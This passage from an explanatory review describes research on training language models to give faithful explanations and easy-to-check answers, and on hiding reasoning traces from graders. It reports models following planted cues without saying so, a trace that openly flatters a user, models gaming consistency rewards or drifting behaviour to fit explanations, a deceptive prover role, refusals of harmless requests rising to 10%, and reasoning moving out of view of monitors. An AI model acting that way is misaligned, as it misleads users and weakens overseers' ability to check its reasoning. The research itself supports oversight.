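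In their main experiments, the change is the removal of a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". The model answers the question with the cue and without it. The simulator reads the version with the cue, along with the trace and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to state openly that the cue influenced it, and tries up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful trace more likely and the original one less likely:

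loss = −R log p(good trace, answer) − 0.4 × R log(1 − p(bad trace, answer))

The weight R depends on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator that saw only the answer. People don't write any of the explanations, and Hase and Potts do not penalise the model for following the professor.

Accuracy would be a poor measure of success here. On general-knowledge questions, the training cues changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, about 35% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted "no influence" would be right 65% of the time. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

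G-mean = √(influenced answers correctly identified × uninfluenced answers correctly identified)

A simulator that never identifies an influence has a G-mean of zero. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator identified 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The model's accuracy usually changed by only one or two points.

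Prompting the model to reason faithfully achieved less than training. The best of several prompts for Qwen3-235B described the simulation test to the model, and training did 25 points better. Rewriting the traces also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean that rewriting reached in two. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed the length.

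The results were much weaker when the changes did not involve a planted cue. In these tests, a language model wrote related questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Training improved the simulator's predictions by about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better traces. The model can learn to give the obvious explanation when there is a planted cue, but its answer to a related question may depend on many things it did not write down.

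### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

If a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, a developer can change either one to make them agree. *Self-CTRL*, by Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), allows either to change. The model describes how it handles a type of request and separately responds to a specific request of that type. The reward is higher when the description fits the response.

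The researchers first used a task in which they could calculate the fit exactly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases, but told it the biases of only 50. If the model produces h heads in n flips and reports that the coin lands heads with probability b, its reward is the log probability of those flips:

reward = h log b + (n − h) log(1 − b)

If the model produces 7 heads in 10 flips, reporting a bias of 0.7 gets a reward of −6.1, and reporting 0.5 gets −6.9. The reward is highest when the reported bias b equals the share of heads the model produced, so the model can learn to report its bias without seeing the right answer.

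Pres and colleagues trained on 40 of the remaining coins and kept 10 for testing. They measured how well the reported biases matched the model's flips using R², which is 1 for an exact match and 0 if the reports do no better than giving the average for every coin. Training raised R² on the ten test coins from 0.24 to 0.64. Giving another model the true biases of the 40 coins produced an R² of 0.62 on the same test.

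In the second task, the model wrote rules for handling sensitive requests, such as requests for hate speech. The same model also acted as a jury whose members followed different ethical theories and scored whether each response complied with the rule.

Training only the explanations raised the normalised gain from −9% to 81%. In another test, a second language model read the rules and wrote requests that the first model should refuse if the rules were accurate. The first model refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. Training only the behaviour cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. It also left the explanations unhelpful, with a gain of −29%. Training both gave a gain of 66%, and 3.5% of the harmful requests succeeded.

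Consistency is easy to achieve with a vague rule. In early versions, models often collapsed towards "be safe" for every type of request, a principle that fits almost any response and so doesn't predict which one the model will give. A model can also be perfectly consistent by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. Pres and colleagues therefore required each rule to state what the model would and would not write, and penalised refusals that the rule did not call for. They used jurors with different ethical theories because a vague rule should produce disagreement among them.

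The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses and some that it answers. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything, so a vague rule scored as well as a specific one.

### How far the gains carry over

A developer cannot train on every factor that might influence a model, so these methods are useful only if the model learns something more general than the cues it trained on. The table shows results outside the training conditions.

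| What the model learned | New questions or tasks | New cues or kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| To mention inserted words or hints | Correlation of up to 0.69 on unseen tasks | From words to hints: 0.18 for Llama. Little or nothing from hints to words, or for Qwen |
| To name the most influential word | Signs of improvement on unseen tasks | Also better at hiding or replacing that word |
| To write traces that reveal cues | G-mean 28 to 47 points higher on three unseen datasets | Unseen cues for an answer: 35% → 70%. Cues against an answer: 53% → 57% |
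| To describe its own rules | Rules and responses more consistent for two unseen types of request | Not tested on deliberately adversarial requests |

Cheah and colleagues also report the same figure, 0.69, for both of their experiments. The gains generally carried over well to new questions but much less reliably to new kinds of influence. A model that had learned to admit following a professor's suggestion barely improved at admitting that it had avoided an option because a comment marked that option as incorrect. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and more general changes to the question.

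Training on a wider range of influences may help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments to find its causes. A language model reads 30 responses to each prompt and picks out an odd behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

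In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returned numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returned numbers from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused it.

These experiments supply questions with known answers. The model sees its own earlier response and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on such questions. Both improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts. Both also became much better at predicting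 whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training had included no planted hints.

This is the broadest transfer among the methods here, but it concerns yes-or-no predictions. A developer who already has an edit in mind can test it directly. An explanation would be more useful because it could reveal a cause nobody had thought of, but when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations, the results were weaker and mixed. Cheah and colleagues had likewise found that models trained to detect an influence did not learn to disclose it.

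Karvonen and colleagues gave one model three tools for reading another model's internal activations. With the tools, it predicted the effects of edits no better than it did from the conversation alone.

### What a high score can hide

The reward covers only the changes that someone tests. In the four-factor example, if the developer never paints over the patch, the explanation "the border is smooth" is right about the border, the colour and the size, so it earns a perfect score even though it leaves out the shortcut. Testing one factor at a time can also miss a shortcut. If either a smooth border or a patch is enough for the classifier to answer "benign", changing only one of them never flips the answer, and an explanation that mentions neither looks correct. An automated search like CHIVE's can test more changes than a person would think of, but it can still miss rare behaviour. Mayne and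 colleagues caution that even a good average score may not be enough assurance where safety is critical.

A model may also earn the reward by changing its behaviour to fit its explanations. Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential words before training and did not update the labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of their gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. Such a change in behaviour is easier to rule out for Hase and Potts's planted cues, because a simulator given only the answers did about as well before training as after.

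Such a change can be desirable. Patients benefit, for example, if a classifier's explanations describe it as ignoring patches and training makes that description true. But a diagnostic model could also become easier to explain by using a crude rule, such as calling every large mole malignant. Pres and colleagues warn that their method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. Developers should therefore check a model's accuracy and behaviour as well as its explanations.

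An accurate explanation can still describe unwanted behaviour. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user has eaten the last donut, which her husband wanted, and asks whether this was wrong, adding that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no" and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it again answered "no", but reasoned that the act was wrong and that it would adjust its response to match her view. The new trace reveals the flattery, so a developer can correct it, but the reward does not discourage flattery.

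### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

A patient may care more about whether a diagnosis is right than about how the model reached it, and an older method trains models to give answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had a language model solve school mathematics problems while a smaller model, the verifier, learned to recognise correct solutions. They rewarded the larger model for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in one role and wrong solutions in another. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so it learned to resist the tricks that had fooled it.

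Over the course of training, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions from the honest role and worse at judging those from the deceptive role. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to follow.

In this method, unlike training on approval, the developer knows the right answers and rewards acceptance only when it comes with the intended result. Needing the right answers limits the method's use, because developers often have no answer key for the questions on which people most need help. A solution that is easy to check also need not be faithful. A model could guess an answer from a cue and then write a valid proof of it. The proof would be good enough for mathematics, but it would not show how the model behaves when the cue is wrong.

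### Keeping reasoning traces away from graders

Developers can also reduce the pressure on a model to write convincing reasoning by hiding the reasoning trace from the grader. A grader that sees only the final answer cannot raise the score for a persuasive trace or lower it for one that admits to cheating.

This separation can fail by accident. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, graders saw reasoning traces during some of the reinforcement learning of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI examined whether this had made the traces less useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewers mostly agreed with its analysis.

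Hase and Potts's method conflicts with this practice because it trains the traces directly. It rewards disclosure instead of approval, but the model still learns to write its reasoning for a reader who scores it. One way to avoid the conflict is to leave the trace untrained and reward a separate explanation. Cheah and colleagues do something close to this by having their model answer first and then rewarding the explanation it writes afterwards.

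Hiding traces from graders does not guarantee that the traces contain the reasoning that matters. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a habit that training rewards in answers may spread to traces. A model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers believe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.
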